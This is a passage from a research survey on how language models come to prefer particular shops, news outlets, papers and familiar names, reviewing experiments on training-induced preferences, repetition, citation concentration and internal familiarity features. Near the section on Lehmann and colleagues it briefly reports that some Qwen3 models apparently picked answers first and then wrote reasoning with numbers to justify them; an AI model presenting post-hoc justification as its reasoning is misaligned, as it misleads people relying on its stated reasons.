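Both shops appeared in every training prompt in all three versions, so exposure can't explain these differences. Only the shops' association with the better product changed. Training can therefore create a source preference without making one name more familiar than the other. This does not show that existing preferences arose in the same way. The final test used only equally suitable products, so it also doesn't show whether the new preference would have outweighed a real difference between them.

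The same method can remove or reverse a preference. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress in 54 to 63 per cent of equal comparisons. Training on pairs in which Amazon had the better product half the time reduced this to between 50 and 52 per cent. After training on pairs in which Amazon had the better product only 20 per cent of the time, the models chose it in 18 to 25 per cent of comparisons.

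### Filling in missing information

The second proposed cause is that models use the source to guess what the text leaves out. In one example, a user wanted a children's *Star Wars* shirt for under $50, and neither listing gave a price. The agent chose the Walmart listing over the eBay one, citing "typical Walmart pricing".

Song and colleagues tested this by adding the same acceptable price to both products. In separate runs they left the price out and added an instruction instead. One instruction told the model that the web address had nothing to do with price, and the other that the avoided shop was usually cheap. The table gives how often each model chose the product from the preferred shop, where 50 per cent would mean no preference:

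| Model | No change | Same price added | Told the address is irrelevant to price | Told the avoided shop is cheap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 69% | 65% | 68% | 52% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96% | 89% | 97% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 66% | 83% | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96% | 94% | 98% | 74% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 88% | 59% | 88% | 76% |

Missing prices explain much of the preference in only some models. Adding the price removed about three quarters of Tulu's departure from an even split, but hardly changed Qwen's choices. Qwen may have used the shop's name as a proxy for something else the listings omitted, such as quality or delivery, or relied on the name for another reason.

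Telling the models to disregard the address had almost no effect, much like Khan and colleagues' instruction about news sources. Giving the models an opposing belief worked better, but this requires knowing which source they avoid, and the belief may be false.

All the experiments on causes used shopping tasks. In scholarly search, a short extract might leave out whether a study was peer reviewed or how many people took part, and a model might reasonably infer these details from the journal's name. Song and colleagues did not test this with papers.

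### Stated popularity and repeated claims

Experiments with invented sources can separate what a name conveys from how often the model has seen it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave thirteen open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, place or thing, such as someone's nationality. They measured how much the answer changed when each table had an invented source:

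source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables alone),

where A is the answer that one of the tables supports. A positive value means that the sources moved the model towards that answer.

The models generally trusted government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also tended to side with newspapers that had a higher stated circulation and social media users with more followers. The models could not have known these sources from training, so they must have relied on the kind of source and the popularity figures in the prompt. In a similar test, Khan and colleagues replaced journal names with a number based on recent citations, and models consistently favoured the higher number. Signs of fame can therefore sway a model even when it has no memory of the source.

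Repeating a table could reverse these preferences, and repetition mattered far more than the number of sources that agreed. With one table from a government agency and one from a social media user, the models favoured the agency. When the prompt showed the user's table twice, all thirteen models switched to the user's claim, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. Two copies of the table from two different users had a similar effect, at 34 points. When a single table named both users as its sources, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the agency.

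Schuster and colleagues compare this to the illusory truth effect, in which people find a statement more believable if they have encountered it before. The repetition was in the prompt, not in training, so the result is most relevant to systems that search, where several copies of one press release might outweigh a single better source. The models had to answer immediately, and might have resisted repetition better if they could have reasoned through the conflict first.

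Telling models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually didn't restore their original preferences. Further training worked better. The researchers trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer whether or not the prompt repeated a table. This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 per cent and kept at least 72.5 per cent of the original source preferences.

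### Which news outlets do AI search systems cite?

AI search systems give a large share of their news citations to a few outlets, though the share varies widely between companies. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 citations that twelve models produced between March and May 2025, of which 9 per cent went to news. The twenty most cited outlets received 67 per cent of OpenAI's news citations, compared with 32 per cent of Google's and 28.5 per cent of Perplexity's. Reuters alone received 23 per cent of OpenAI's. Human readers also concentrate on a few outlets, but *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that AI systems cite a narrower set than audiences visit in 67 to 86 per cent of countries. News is still a small part of what these systems cite, and *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found few news outlets among the 25 websites that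 generative search engines cite most. Yang could not separate the search engine's ranking from the model's choice, so the concentration in news citations may arise before the model is given any names.

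## What preference is left when names and citation counts are hidden?

Models still favour some papers over others when they cannot see the authors, journals or citation counts, and models from different companies favour largely the same papers. Alemohammad and colleagues showed this in August 2026, in an experiment where the prompt supplied every paper under an invented name. Their result is the strongest challenge so far to the idea that models choose papers for their fame. But the experiment left out the most famous papers, so it cannot show how much fame would add.

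### Ten papers out of thirty

Alemohammad and colleagues collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small model to imitate a larger one. Each paper had between 50 and 500 citations. They kept the title and abstract, but replaced the authors' names with a single invented surname, assigned a new year at random, and removed the journal and citation count.

A model then received a panel of thirty randomly drawn papers and wrote either a review of the topic or an argument for a position, citing at most ten of the papers. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, each did this 120 times with the same panels. Each paper appeared in about thirty panels.

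As a baseline, the researchers replaced every reference list that a model wrote with the same number of papers drawn at random from the same panel. Some papers were drawn more often by luck, and the top twelve (a tenth of the total) received 15.6 per cent of the citations. In the models' lists, the top tenth received between 23.3 and 30.2 per cent. Each model made about 1,200 citations, so 30.2 per cent is about thirty for each of the top twelve papers. The model with the most concentrated citations must have cited these papers most of the times they appeared.

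Each model also left between 2 and 20 of the papers uncited. If citations were chosen at random, a paper would have about a one in three chance of being cited each time it appeared, so its chance of going uncited thirty times in a row would be about one in 190,000. None of 4,000 random simulations produced more than one such paper.

To measure concentration across all 120 papers, the researchers used the index

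H = Σ (cⱼ / K)²,

where cⱼ is the number of citations to paper j and K is the total. H is 1 if a single paper takes every citation, and about 0.008 if all 120 papers get the same number. They proved that the amount by which H exceeds its random value depends on how much a model's reference lists overlap. Two lists of ten, chosen at random from two different panels, have 0.83 papers in common on average. For a typical model the figure was about 1.33, because it applied nearly the same preferences to every panel.

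### One ranking shared by eleven models

For each model, the researchers scored every paper by how much more or less often the model cited it than random choice would. The average correlation between two models' scores was 0.65, or 0.71 after a correction for chance variation. One shared ranking accounted for 68 to 73 per cent of the variation across the eleven models. Correlations were only slightly higher between models from the same company (0.77 to 0.83) than between models from different companies (0.63 to 0.70).

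The models also agreed on individual papers more often than they would have by chance. In 2.5 per cent of cases, all eleven models cited the same paper from the same panel. If each had independently cited a third of the papers, this would have happened in about one in 177,000 cases. In 19 per cent of cases, no model cited the paper, compared with about 1 per cent if they had chosen independently at the same rate.

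Using several models does little to spread citations more widely. An equal mixture of all eleven left 72 per cent of the excess overlap between reference lists. The best mixture the researchers could find reduced this to about 55 per cent, mainly by dropping the eight most concentrated models. Using only the least concentrated model left 60 per cent.

How surprising this agreement is depends on the baseline it is compared with. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) re-examined earlier findings that models agree too often on multiple-choice tests, including one from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. When Jo and colleagues adjusted for some questions being harder than others, much of the excess agreement disappeared. They warned that this adjustment can hide real similarity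 if all the models in the sample are alike.

The same objection applies here, because random choice treats all thirty papers as equally worth citing. Judging by their titles, some of the 120 papers are only loosely related to the topic. One is about learning to play Minecraft and another is about agile flight in cluttered environments. Eleven sensible authors reviewing knowledge distillation might all leave these out, and so would also agree more often than random choice predicts.

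Agreement on one narrow topic may not extend to others. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, found systematic differences in how two models scored the quality of journal articles. For example, Gemma 3 27B gave machine-learning research relatively higher scores than GPT-OSS-120B did.

### Did experts choose the same papers?

If the models were recognising the most suitable papers, people who know the field should favour the same papers. Eight researchers familiar with knowledge distillation chose papers from 53 of the same panels, under the same limit of ten. The tenth of papers they chose most often received 18.9 per cent of their citations, compared with 18.7 per cent under random choice. (The random figure is higher than before because chance has a larger effect with fewer panels.) Their lists shared an average of about three papers with those of the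 leading models, which is what chance would produce. The models' lists overlapped with one another about twice as much.

The experts only had to pick papers, but the models also had to write a text around them. Alemohammad and colleagues therefore asked the models for just a list, using the same 53 panels. The models' top tenth still took 22.9 to 34.5 per cent, so having to write a text does not explain the difference.

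A larger problem is that one person completed 41 of the 53 panels. The researchers estimated that any preference the experts shared was at most 7.5 per cent as strong as the average model's, but this estimate mostly reflects that one person's choices, which look odd. The experts' choices on half of the panels barely predicted which papers they favoured on the other half, with a correlation of 0.03. Perhaps the main expert chose papers that went well together in each panel, so that the same paper was useful in one and not in another, but clicking through the task without much thought would produce the same result.

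Expert choices of this kind can be unstable even when people take care. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) compared a human annotator's choice of four key references with models' choices, and noted that an expert who makes one pass may leave out references they would consider important on reflection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked an average of 1.72 of the annotator's four references, and at least one of them in 90 per cent of cases. Several sets of references can be defensible, so disagreement with one expert does not show that the models chose badly. Alemohammad and colleagues' comparison still suggests that the models' ranking is not obvious to every knowledgeable reader, but it would be much stronger with more experts, each completing many panels.

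### Wording, names or content

The papers were real and public, so the models may have seen them in training. A model could have recognised an abstract and remembered how often people cite the paper, even with the authors' names hidden. The researchers ran three kinds of experiment, mainly with GPT-5 mini, to find out what the models were responding to.

They first had each of the eleven models rewrite all 120 titles and abstracts, then had GPT-5 mini choose from the same panels again. Four of the eleven sets of rewrites kept the meaning while sharing almost no five-word sequences with the originals. With these, GPT-5 mini's scores for the papers correlated with its original scores at 0.96 to 1.00, after a correction for chance. The correlation was lowest, at about 0.92, for two sets that had altered the meaning. GPT-5 mini was evidently not relying on remembered phrases.

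Next, the researchers moved each title and abstract to a different record, but kept the record's invented surname, year and place in every panel. GPT-5 mini's preference moved with the text. In six such rearrangements, the text accounted for about 96 per cent of the preference that the researchers could attribute to either the text or the record. GPT-4.1 mini gave a similar result.

In the third experiment, the researchers kept the text the same but changed the names, years, panels and order. Any two sets of scores had only the text in common, so the correlation between them estimates how much of the variation is due to content. The correlation averaged 0.89, hence the researchers' figure of about 90 per cent.

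The invented names and years accounted for roughly another 5 per cent, and the rest came from chance and from the make-up and order of the panels. Most of the 5 per cent was due to the surname, although it had no connection to the paper. The researchers could not explain why some surnames were more attractive than others, and neither length nor first letter accounted for it. Names can therefore still have a small effect in an experiment designed to remove them.

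A model might still recognise a paper from its ideas, however they are worded. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, showed models and people the titles and abstracts of papers published after the models' training, with five possible authors for each. The model Qwen2.5-72B ranked the true author first 42 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for twenty graduate researchers and 20 per cent expected from guessing. Qwen could not have memorised these papers, so it must have connected their subjects with what it had learned about the authors. Choosing from five names is easier than identifying a paper unprompted. But Alemohammad and colleagues' papers date from 2015 to 2022, so models could have been trained on the papers themselves.

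### Citation history or a sense of what is citable

Alemohammad and colleagues leave two explanations open. The models may have absorbed a consensus about which papers people cite, and stored it in a form that depends on a paper's meaning rather than its exact words. Or they may have a similar sense of what a citable paper reads like. Only the first explanation depends on a paper's citation history, so the second would apply equally to a paper nobody had cited.

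The models' favourites suggest what this sense might be. Papers ranked higher when they used terms central to the method, such as "teacher", "student" and "soft", and lower when they used terms from applications such as video, speech or medicine. The models' shared ranking had a correlation of 0.54 with this keyword measure, and the experts' ranking had a correlation of 0.26. "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features" was near the top, and a paper on detecting objects in 3D was near the bottom. The researchers chose the keywords themselves after the main experiment, so the measure is only a rough description.

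A model can predict a paper's citations from its text alone. *ForeCite* (2025) trained models to estimate papers' monthly citation rates, and their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.826 with the actual rates for papers held back from training. The predictions relied heavily on titles and abstracts. This shows that a model could develop a preference for citable-sounding papers that resembles knowledge of their actual citations. It doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot has learned to predict citations from text, because ForeCite's models were trained directly on citation rates.

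How a paper is presented can also affect whether a model picks it. In an older experiment, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI AI Bias*, gave models two abstracts of the same paper, so citation history could not affect the choice. One abstract was by the paper's authors and the other by GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, and the models were asked which paper belonged in a literature review. Seven of the eight models chose GPT-4's version 70 to 82 per cent of the time. GPT-4 may have written better abstracts, since human assistants also chose its version in 60 per cent of cases. Models seem to share a dimension of this preference with one another, since *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), a re-analysis of a later version of the experiment, found no sign that models preferred their own abstracts to those by other models.

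This does not conflict with the rewriting experiment, in which Laurito and colleagues compared a rewritten abstract with an original, so the rewriting could favour one side. In Alemohammad and colleagues' version, every paper in the panel had the same kind of rewrite. Style therefore cannot explain why models preferred some of these papers to others, though it may still influence models in general.

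### When model-written papers join the pool

Alemohammad and colleagues also tested what happens as models' own papers accumulate. Four OpenAI models and four Google models went through twelve rounds, with 120 model-written papers added to the pool after each. The Claude models were left out because they could not keep to ten citations in later rounds. By the last round the pool had 1,440 papers, of which 120 were real. The panels were still random, so a citation did not make a paper more likely to appear again, as it would under the Matthew effect.

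The models' citations were still more concentrated than random choice would predict. In the last round, the top tenth of papers took 31.1 to 40.3 per cent of citations, compared with 29.1 per cent under random choice. The random figure had risen because each paper now appeared in very few panels. Some concentration remained even among the model-written papers, but different models now tended to favour different ones. The correlation between the models' scores was 0.20 for model-written papers and 0.68 for real ones.

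As the rounds went on, the models became more likely to cite a real paper when one appeared in a panel. The average rate rose from 33 to 63 per cent, and the strongest model's rate reached 92 per cent. But by then real papers appeared so rarely that their share of all citations fell to about 16 per cent.

The rate rises partly because a real paper has a better chance when most of its rivals are papers the model is less likely to cite. The researchers tested this by comparing panels from the same round that happened to contain different numbers of real papers. For each additional real rival, Gemini 3.1 Pro was about 3 percentage points less likely to cite a given real paper. For GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

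Competition does not seem to be the whole explanation. When the first model-written papers joined the pool, models cited them almost exactly as often as the real ones. By the last round, models cited real papers 63 per cent of the time and the first model-written batch 40 per cent. A fixed preference would not easily explain this gap, because the two groups started out almost equal. Real papers may have stood out more once nearly all the other papers were model-written, although the experiment did not test this.

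Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, found that models favour their own writing over original sources. They had models answer questions using web pages, expanded some of the answers into articles, and added these articles to the sources for the next round. The models cited their own articles more often than the original pages, even after a control for quality. In 80 per cent of 1,528 simulations, the answers eventually became almost identical. These results may differ from Alemohammad and colleagues' because the articles repeated the model's own answer to the same question, and so supported what the model was already inclined to write. The papers in Alemohammad and colleagues' pool did not supply a ready-made answer.

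### What could availability still explain?

The experiment can show only so much about fame, because its papers had between 50 and 500 citations. If Niimi's thresholds for recall apply even roughly here, the models may have recognised some of the papers, but the pool contained none of the works they would know best. Models can evidently have a strong preference even when there are no famous papers to choose. The experiment did not test how a famous paper would do against these 120, and the gap between models and people when citing from memory may still be due largely to fame.

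The first batch of model-written papers offers a more direct test of familiarity, because they could not have been in the training text. If familiarity gave papers a large advantage, models should have cited the real papers more often from the start, but they did not. However, the models wrote the new papers specifically about knowledge distillation, and Laurito and colleagues' results suggest that models may favour model-written abstracts. Either factor could have given the new papers an advantage that cancelled out a benefit from familiarity.

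In a pilot without the limit of ten, models cited 22 to 27 of the thirty papers, and their citations were no more concentrated than random choice would produce. They may still have had preferences, which are much harder to detect without a limit. A model that cites 25 papers from every panel cites the average paper 83 per cent of the time, so even a paper it always cites gets only 1.2 times the average. Strong favourites could therefore raise the top tenth's share of citations from 10 to only about 12 per cent, before allowing for luck.

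Availability could also work through ideas instead of individual papers. Discussions of knowledge distillation probably mention teachers, students and soft labels far more often than 3D object detection. A model writing a review may produce the common ideas first and then look for papers in the panel that match them. It would then favour papers on central methods without recognising any of them, and changing the names or the wording would make no difference. An author who knows the field well might choose the same papers because those ideas really are central, so we cannot tell from the choices alone whether they reflect frequent exposure or sound judgement.

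## Do models use familiarity as a stand-in for the right answer?

Models do this to some extent. Early in training, they tend to answer factual questions with whichever name has appeared more often in their training text, and finished models still lean slightly towards better-known names. Most of the evidence comes from questions such as which of two countries is larger. Unlike a request for references, these have a right answer, so researchers can count how often a model picks a familiar name over the correct one. Researchers have also found internal activity that reflects whether a model can recall facts about a name. This activity affects whether the model answers or declines, but the experiments don't show that it affects which of two sources a model would cite.

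### Frequency first, then position, then the facts

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracks small models through training as they learn to say which of two countries is larger. The models had 163 million weights and trained twice on about a billion tokens of text. Models this small don't learn the comparison from ordinary text, so the researchers added synthetic sentences that stated the answer for pairs of countries. Every 200 training steps, they asked the model about each pair in both orders. They fitted a formula to predict its answers from how often each country had appeared in the text so far, which country the question named first, and the countries' true areas. If leaving out one of these factors made the predictions much worse, the model's answers probably depended on it.

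When the made-up sentences formed 0.1 per cent of the text, the models at first favoured the country that had appeared more often. This tendency peaked around step 200 and faded by step 1,000. They then chose by position, picking whichever country the question named first or whichever it named last. From about step 2,500, they increasingly picked the larger country. With ten times as many made-up sentences, the models skipped the position phase. With a tenth as many, or none, they never learned the comparison and kept answering by position.

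To test whether frequency caused the early preference, Chan and colleagues changed how often the training text mentioned each country. They selected passages that mentioned countries about equally often and evened out the made-up sentences. In the original mixture, the most mentioned country appeared about 6,800 times as often as the least mentioned; the changes reduced that ratio to 11. The preference for frequently mentioned countries nearly disappeared, and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. The same happened with questions about countries' GDP. For questions about which of two people was born later, evening out the made-up sentences mattered most, perhaps because ordinary text rarely mentions many of those people.

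This causal intervention gives good evidence that unequal exposure produces the early preference. However, choosing passages that mention Madagascar as often as the United States also changes what the passages are about, and Chan and colleagues could not rule out that this affected the results.

### Is the early preference a heuristic?

Picking the more frequently mentioned country is a reasonable way to guess which is larger. Across countries, the logarithms of area and of mentions have a correlation of 0.62. If the two together follow a bell-shaped (bivariate normal) distribution, the more mentioned country is the larger one in

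1/2 + arcsin(0.62) / π ≈ 71 per cent

of pairs. By Goldstein and Gigerenzer's standard, a person who relied on this rule would be using a valid cue.

However, the models don't seem to have been using frequency as evidence about size. Chan and colleagues also studied OLMo-2, a family of open models trained on ordinary text without any made-up sentences. They asked nine kinds of question about things like films' box-office earnings and universities' endowments, with one version asking for the higher value and another for the lower. In the earliest public version of the largest model, which has 32 billion weights, frequency was the best predictor of the model's answers for 15 of the 18 questions, including eight of the nine that asked for the lower value, where the more familiar name is usually wrong.

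The model favoured the more common country name whatever the question. If it had learned that famous countries tend to be large, it would have switched to the less famous one when asked for the smaller. The simplest explanation is that a model near the start of training has learned which words are common but has barely learned to use the question. The result fits the accessibility reading, in which a familiar item is easier to produce, better than the idea that the model judges size by fame.

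The OLMo-2 models mostly went through the phases in the same order, although not every phase appeared for every question. On the areas of countries, the models with 1 and 7 billion weights never got past answering by position. The 13-billion model began to answer correctly after about a trillion tokens and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion. The earliest public versions had already seen billions of tokens, so Chan and colleagues also restarted training the smallest model from scratch. In that run, frequency was the best predictor from the first check, at step 200, for seven of the nine questions. They did not change the training text of any OLMo-2 model, so the causal evidence comes only from the other, smaller models.

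### How much of the preference is left in a finished model?

In the small models, the preference weakened but never quite disappeared. Late in training, these models were still more accurate when the larger country was also the more mentioned one. Familiarity may not explain all of this difference. Larger countries get more mentions, so pairs in which the larger country is also the more mentioned will usually differ more in area, which makes them easier.

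At the end of the main stage of training, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model picked the larger country in both orders of presentation for 78 per cent of pairs and the smaller country in both orders for 9 per cent. For the rest, its answer changed with the order. A preference for the country mentioned more often could therefore have caused a consistent error in at most 9 per cent of pairs.

In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) directly estimated how much finished models use familiarity as a stand-in for the right answer. They asked ten models, with 1 to 32 billion weights, to compare quantities such as river lengths and building heights, and also to give the numbers themselves. Ranking each pair by the model's own numbers would have been more accurate than the model's direct comparisons, so missing knowledge doesn't fully explain the errors.

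To find out what else influenced the answers, Lehmann and colleagues selected comparisons in which four cues varied independently: which item was better known (measured by page views), which came first, which was more closely associated with words such as "longest", and which was larger according to the model's own numbers. Each cue pointed to the right answer in exactly half of the comparisons. They then calculated a risk ratio for each,

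RR = P(correct | cue points to the right answer) / P(correct | cue points to the wrong answer),

where 1 means that the cue makes no difference. For fame, the ratio was between about 1.1 and 1.25. A model that was right half the time when the wrong item was better known would thus be right 55 to 63 per cent of the time when the right item was. The order of the two items mattered more, with a ratio of nearly 2 for one small model. In the largest models, the ratio for their own numbers reached about 1.5.

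The larger models also tended to follow their numbers when these were accurate, consistent across prompts and far apart, and to rely more on fame, order and word association when the numbers were poor. This fits the cue-use reading, in which fame serves as evidence. The smallest models made little or no distinction between good and poor numbers, which looks more like substitution. These are patterns in the answers, though, and nobody tested whether changing the quality of a model's numbers changes its reliance on fame.

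Three Qwen3 models were 5 to 9 percentage points more accurate when they wrote out some reasoning before answering, but their answers still often contradicted their numbers. In some cases, the models seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers in their written reasoning to justify it.

### The popular trap

In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) report a much stronger preference for famous names, but most of their headline figures follow from how they built the test. They took questions with one correct answer, had GPT-4o suggest twenty wrong ones, and measured how famous each was by its Wikipedia page views. They then made several multiple-choice versions of each question, including a "popular trap" in which all three wrong options are more famous than the right one.

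When models answered a question correctly without options but got it wrong in the trap, they chose something more famous than the right answer 99.8 per cent of the time. But every wrong option in the trap is more famous than the right answer, so even a model that picks its wrong answers at random should do this close to 100 per cent of the time. The strong negative correlation the researchers report between being correct and choosing a famous option has the same problem.

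Accuracy is more informative. If fame drew models away from the right answer, they should do worse in the trap than when the wrong options are a random selection. On the questions that require several steps of reasoning, four open models did about as well or better:

| Model | Random wrong options | Popular trap | One very famous and two fairly famous wrong options | Right answer most famous |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
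| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 34.8% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 27.3% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 26.1% | 31.0% |

Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very famous options may be easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. That could hide a real tendency to choose famous options. The mixture of very famous and fairly famous options did lower accuracy by 3 to 6 points, although its options were less famous overall than the trap's, so plausibility probably mattered too. The last column is hard to interpret because many right answers were too obscure for three less famous wrong options to exist, and in those cases the researchers used the random options.

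They also report that stronger models did worse in the trap. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 58.7 per cent, and that of o1-mini, a reasoning model, from 70.1 to 64.5. But the results for these models are inconsistent. Claude is reported to have chosen the right answer 58.7 per cent of the time and one of the two most famous options 50.5 per cent of the time, which comes to more than 100 per cent. In the trap, the right answer is always the least famous of the four options, so no single choice could count towards both figures. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1-mini have the same problem.

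A version in which the correct option was "None of the above" gives a better measure. The other options were one very famous wrong answer and two obscure ones. Models chose the famous answer 34 per cent of the time and the correct option 11 per cent, which leaves 55 per cent for the two obscure answers, or 27.5 per cent each on average. Models thus chose the famous wrong answer about a quarter more often than an obscure one. This measure differs from Lehmann and colleagues' risk ratio, but it also suggests a modest preference for the familiar.

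### Judging popularity by exposure

In the experiments so far, the question was about something else and fame was a side issue. The human research on availability instead mostly asked people to judge frequency itself. The closest equivalent for language models is *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026), which asked two models how popular things are and compared the answers with how often those things appeared in the models' training text.

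The researchers used OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B, whose training text of 7.4 trillion tokens is public. For each of five types of item (people, places, organisations, works of art and products), they took 5,000 examples, counted how often each appeared in the training text under any of its names, and kept the 200 most and 200 least mentioned. The models gave each item a popularity score from 0 to 1,000. In a separate test, the models chose which item was more popular in every possible pair, and the researchers turned these choices into a ranking. The ranking matched how often items appeared in the training text more closely than the scores did.

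| Rank correlation with number of mentions, averaged over the five types | All 400 items | 200 least mentioned | 200 most mentioned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| OLMo-3-7B, choosing between pairs | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, choosing between pairs | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

The correlations for all 400 items look impressive, but they depend on the researchers having removed everything in the middle. Suppose a ranking put the 200 most mentioned items above the 200 least mentioned, and ordered the items within each group at random. Its correlation with the number of mentions would be

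0.75 + 0.25 × r,

where r is the average correlation within the two groups. Since r is zero here, the result is 0.75, about the same as the models achieved. Telling very famous items from very obscure ones is enough to produce a correlation of this size. The figures within each group are a better guide to how finely the models' judgements follow exposure, and they are moderate at best.

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements are closer to exposure than to Wikipedia popularity. They didn't test this, because they compared both the judgements and page views with exposure but never with each other. When the entities being judged were people, for example, exposure, measured by the number of mentions, had a correlation of 0.84 with the larger model's judgements and 0.82 with page views. Given those figures, the correlation between the judgements and page views could be anything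 from about 0.37 to almost 1.

The study shows that a model can roughly judge how well known something is. It doesn't show an availability error, because frequent mention is good evidence of popularity. A test for that error would need items that training text mentions often but few people care about, or the reverse. The least mentioned items come closest to this, because their page views were almost unrelated to their number of mentions. The larger model's judgements of these items still followed mentions to some extent. But page views may be a noisy measure of popularity for obscure items.

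### Features for known and unknown names

If familiarity sways a model's answers, the model must represent it internally. As it processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers, called features, that appear when the text has some property. They can then strengthen or suppress a feature to see whether the output changes.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that distinguish names a model knows from names it doesn't. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. To find the features, they used sparse autoencoders, additional networks trained to break the model's activity down into a small number of features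 at a time. They gave each feature a score,

s = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it),

and looked for features that scored highly for all four types of name. The best were in the middle layers. One was active for the film *12 Angry Men*, and another for the invented title "20 Angry Men".

They then added these features to the model's activity at the name and the tokens that follow the question:

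x_new = x + α d,

where x is the original activity, d is the feature's direction and α is how strongly to add it. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smaller chat model, it declined to answer almost every question about unfamiliar names, and even said it could not answer a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it slightly less likely to decline. In one case, it invented details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Random features gave the researchers a comparison, and removing the unknown-name feature's direction from the weights made the model decline much less often.

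The features seem to work partly through attention, the mechanism that moves information from one token to another. Some parts of the model attend to a name to retrieve facts about it. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced their attention to the name, and strengthening the known-name feature increased it.

This is causal evidence about declining to answer and recalling facts, though the interventions were strong, with additions about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that layer. It is much weaker evidence about how a model chooses a source. Ferrando and colleagues sorted names by whether the model could recall facts about them, not by how often it had seen them. A feature that is active for every known name can't distinguish a well-known paper from an extremely famous one. They also didn't ask the model to choose between two names. If the feature affects citation,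 it may do so by stopping the model from trying to cite papers it barely knows, which would leave the better-known ones.

### The wrong famous paper

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, examines the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper by other people. A review of the study describes the proposed mechanism: the model treats names as unfamiliar and declines by default, unless features for known names suppress this response. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress it, even though the model could not recall one of his papers.

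Familiarity with Karpathy explains why the model answered at all, but not why it chose that paper, which may have come up simply because it was one of the most probable titles in his field. Researchers have usually had to change features that represent the content in order to change which answer a model gives. In the same study, Lindsey and colleagues asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the features for Texas with features for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

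The example is also a single case. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they present are a biased sample of successes. They study a simplified copy of the model, so they treat the resulting explanations as hypotheses and test them by intervening on the original.

Whether a model declines to answer also depends on more than familiarity. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a prompt that led a model to play a small child. This increased the activity of an "I don't know" feature, although the model could normally answer the question. A researcher using that feature to measure familiarity would have wrongly concluded that the model was unfamiliar with the subject.

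### Common tokens and stored facts

Stolfo and colleagues reported in 2024 that some individual neurons push a model's output towards common tokens. These neurons could partly explain why models early in training prefer frequent names. They are a poor explanation for a preference among papers, because a famous paper can have an unusual title and an author with a rare surname, and an obscure one can be by someone called Smith. They could still affect how a model completes a reference it has begun.

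Exposure also leaves a mark on how a model stores facts. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 kinds of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays. For some kinds, one simple formula,

o ≈ W s + b,

converts the model's representation of the subject, s (Miles Davis), into its representation of the answer, o (the trumpet). The same matrix W and vector b work for nearly every musician. To test the formula, the researchers used it to edit the representation of a subject and checked whether the model then gave a different answer, for instance that Miles Davis played the guitar.

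These edits worked best for facts whose subject and answer often appeared together in the training text. The edits' success had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of joint appearances, compared with 0.66 for the subject alone and 0.59 for the answer alone. In OLMo-7B, the edits almost always worked once the subject and answer had appeared together about 1,000 times on average, whether this happened early or late in training. The figure was about 2,000 for GPT-J, another open model, and about 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. With only three models, it isn't clear what determines these numbers.

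Merullo and colleagues also used how well the formula fitted to estimate how often a term had appeared in a model's training text, even for a model whose text they had not used to develop the method. Models therefore contain a measurable trace of exposure, but this doesn't mean that they use it when they answer. The edits changed which fact the model recalled, not how familiar the subject was, so they don't show whether familiarity affects the choice between two known papers.

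### Neurons behind errors in citations

The study most closely related to citation is *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had nine open models write 108,000 computer-science references from memory and checked each title, author list, year, venue and DOI (the identifier that publishers assign to a paper). The models got author lists wrong most often. Even Qwen2.5-32B, which produced the most fully correct references, gave the correct authors only 13 to 16 per cent of the time.

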